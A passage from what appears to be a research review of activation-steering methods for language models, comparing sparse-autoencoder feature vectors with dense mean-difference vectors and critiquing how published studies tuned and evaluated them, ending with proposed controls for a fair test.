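| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 80.6 |

The feature beats the mean difference in seven of eight rows, but in seven rows its score is also within a point of its word's score. The two vectors seem to differ mainly in how they make the answer begin, and "Since" happens to be a better start than "If". The schedule fits this explanation. Under one of Xie's settings, the strength falls from 400 to about 15 after four tokens and 3 after eight, so steering has little influence after the opening words.

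Xie also seems to have chosen the settings using the test scores. In an ablation, one decay rate scored best on GSM8K, at 52.16 percent, and another scored best on SVAMP, at 70.80 percent. The same two figures appear in the main results for the 9B model.

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed a different method for steering robot-control models and used both dense and sparse vectors as baselines, so they had no reason to favor either. For the dense baseline, they subtracted the average activation in failed attempts at a task from the average in successful ones. For the sparse baseline, they trained a small SAE on each task's activations and took the same difference in feature space. They kept only features that were active at least 0.5 percent of the time and at least twice as strong on average in one group as in the other.

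The sparse baseline had a higher average success rate than the dense baseline in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark. Over all seven, it raised success by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the dense baseline. This is some of the best evidence that filtering a mean difference through a dictionary can help, but the tuning was not quite equal. Miao and colleagues tried four strengths for each baseline, up to 1 for the dense vector and up to 2 for the sparse one, so the dense vector might have done better at a strength above 1, which they did not test.

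They also picked the best strength for each task from the same 30 test episodes they used for scoring. At a success rate near one half, a result from 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if steering did nothing, the best of four independent results would be about 9 points too high on average. The episodes shared random seeds, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the dense baseline's gain. The inflation affects the comparison between the baselines less, because both were tested at four strengths.

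Task success tests the first claim and part of the second, since a robot that loses its coordination will fail. It doesn't test the third. That would require steering a robot for opening a drawer and then asking it to do something else.

### What the existing benchmarks cover

There appears to be no published AxBench score for any vector built from both labels and an unsupervised dictionary, such as the vectors from FGAA, SDCV or SAE-RSV. The AxBench results for dictionary methods mostly concern the choice of a single feature. The best known are those of Jørgensen and Hansen, who used their own concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests a filter in which a language model uses descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output to judge whether it will steer well. The evaluation averages the steering score over different shares of the 500 concepts kept, which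 makes it harder for a filter to score well by discarding most of them. On Gemma-2-2B, the filter scored 23.2 percent higher than no filter and 30.5 percent higher than Arad and colleagues' output score. If both figures refer to the same average, filtering by output score did about 6 percent worse than not filtering.

One paper reports a measure called the side effect ratio. The method in *CorrSteer* (2025) steers with SAE features that correlate with correct answers. From the published counts, the ratio appears to be

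SER = spoiled / (spoiled + corrected)

where "spoiled" counts answers that steering turned from right to wrong and "corrected" counts the reverse. On MMLU, one version spoiled 182 answers and corrected 697, for a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers. For the same net gain of 515, it must have spoiled about 1,100. This comparison holds the effect equal, and it clearly favors the features over fine-tuning.

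The ratio is weaker evidence about dense vectors. *CorrSteer* attributes the mean difference's high ratio to its dense activation space, but any method that fails to improve accuracy will have a ratio of 0.5 or more, so a high ratio may only mean that the vector didn't work. The ratio also doesn't measure unrelated behavior, because all the counted answers come from the task that steering was meant to improve.

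Duan comes closer to measuring that by checking which later-layer features the steering disturbs. Applying the same check to a mean-difference vector and a hybrid vector with equal effects on the target would test the third claim inside the model. But a change in a feature may not affect the text, and measuring side effects with SAE features could favor vectors made from SAE features, so researchers would still need to test the model's answers.

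### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a hybrid method needs at least five controls:

1. **A dense vector with equal tuning.** It should use the same examples, act on the same tokens and get as many tries at its settings. If the hybrid involves training, the dense vector should be trained too.
2. **A prompt** that asks for the behavior, both as a competitor and as a reference for side effects.
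3. **Random features** from the same dictionary, with the same tuning, to check that the choice of features matters.
4. **A held-out choice of strength**, made on different prompts from those used for the final score.
5. **Enough test prompts.** If two methods each answer 50 questions and succeed about half the time, the difference between them has a standard error of 10 points. With 800 questions it is 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a difference of 5. Using the same questions for both methods usually lowers the number required.

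The table shows how six hybrid methods compare in their main tests:

| Method | Dense vector | Prompt | Random features | Held-out strength | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | yes | no | no | no | 256 texts, one opening |
| FGAA | yes, with less tuning | no | no | not reported | 100 texts, one opening |
| SAE-RSV | yes, with less tuning | no | no | no | 50 questions per behavior |
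| DESSIRT | no | yes | no | no | 200 topics |
| Features matched to forum tags | no | yes | yes | yes | 20 instructions per feature |
| Token gating (CFP and CLABS) | no | yes | no | yes | 300 prompts |

None of the six has both a dense-vector baseline and a steering strength chosen on held-out prompts. The three with a dense-vector baseline also lack a prompting baseline, so they can show that a hybrid beats the mean difference but not that steering was worth doing. YaPO has the most suitable dense baseline, though it was probably poorly tuned. The forum-tag experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen would be the easiest to complete because it mainly lacks the mean-difference baseline.
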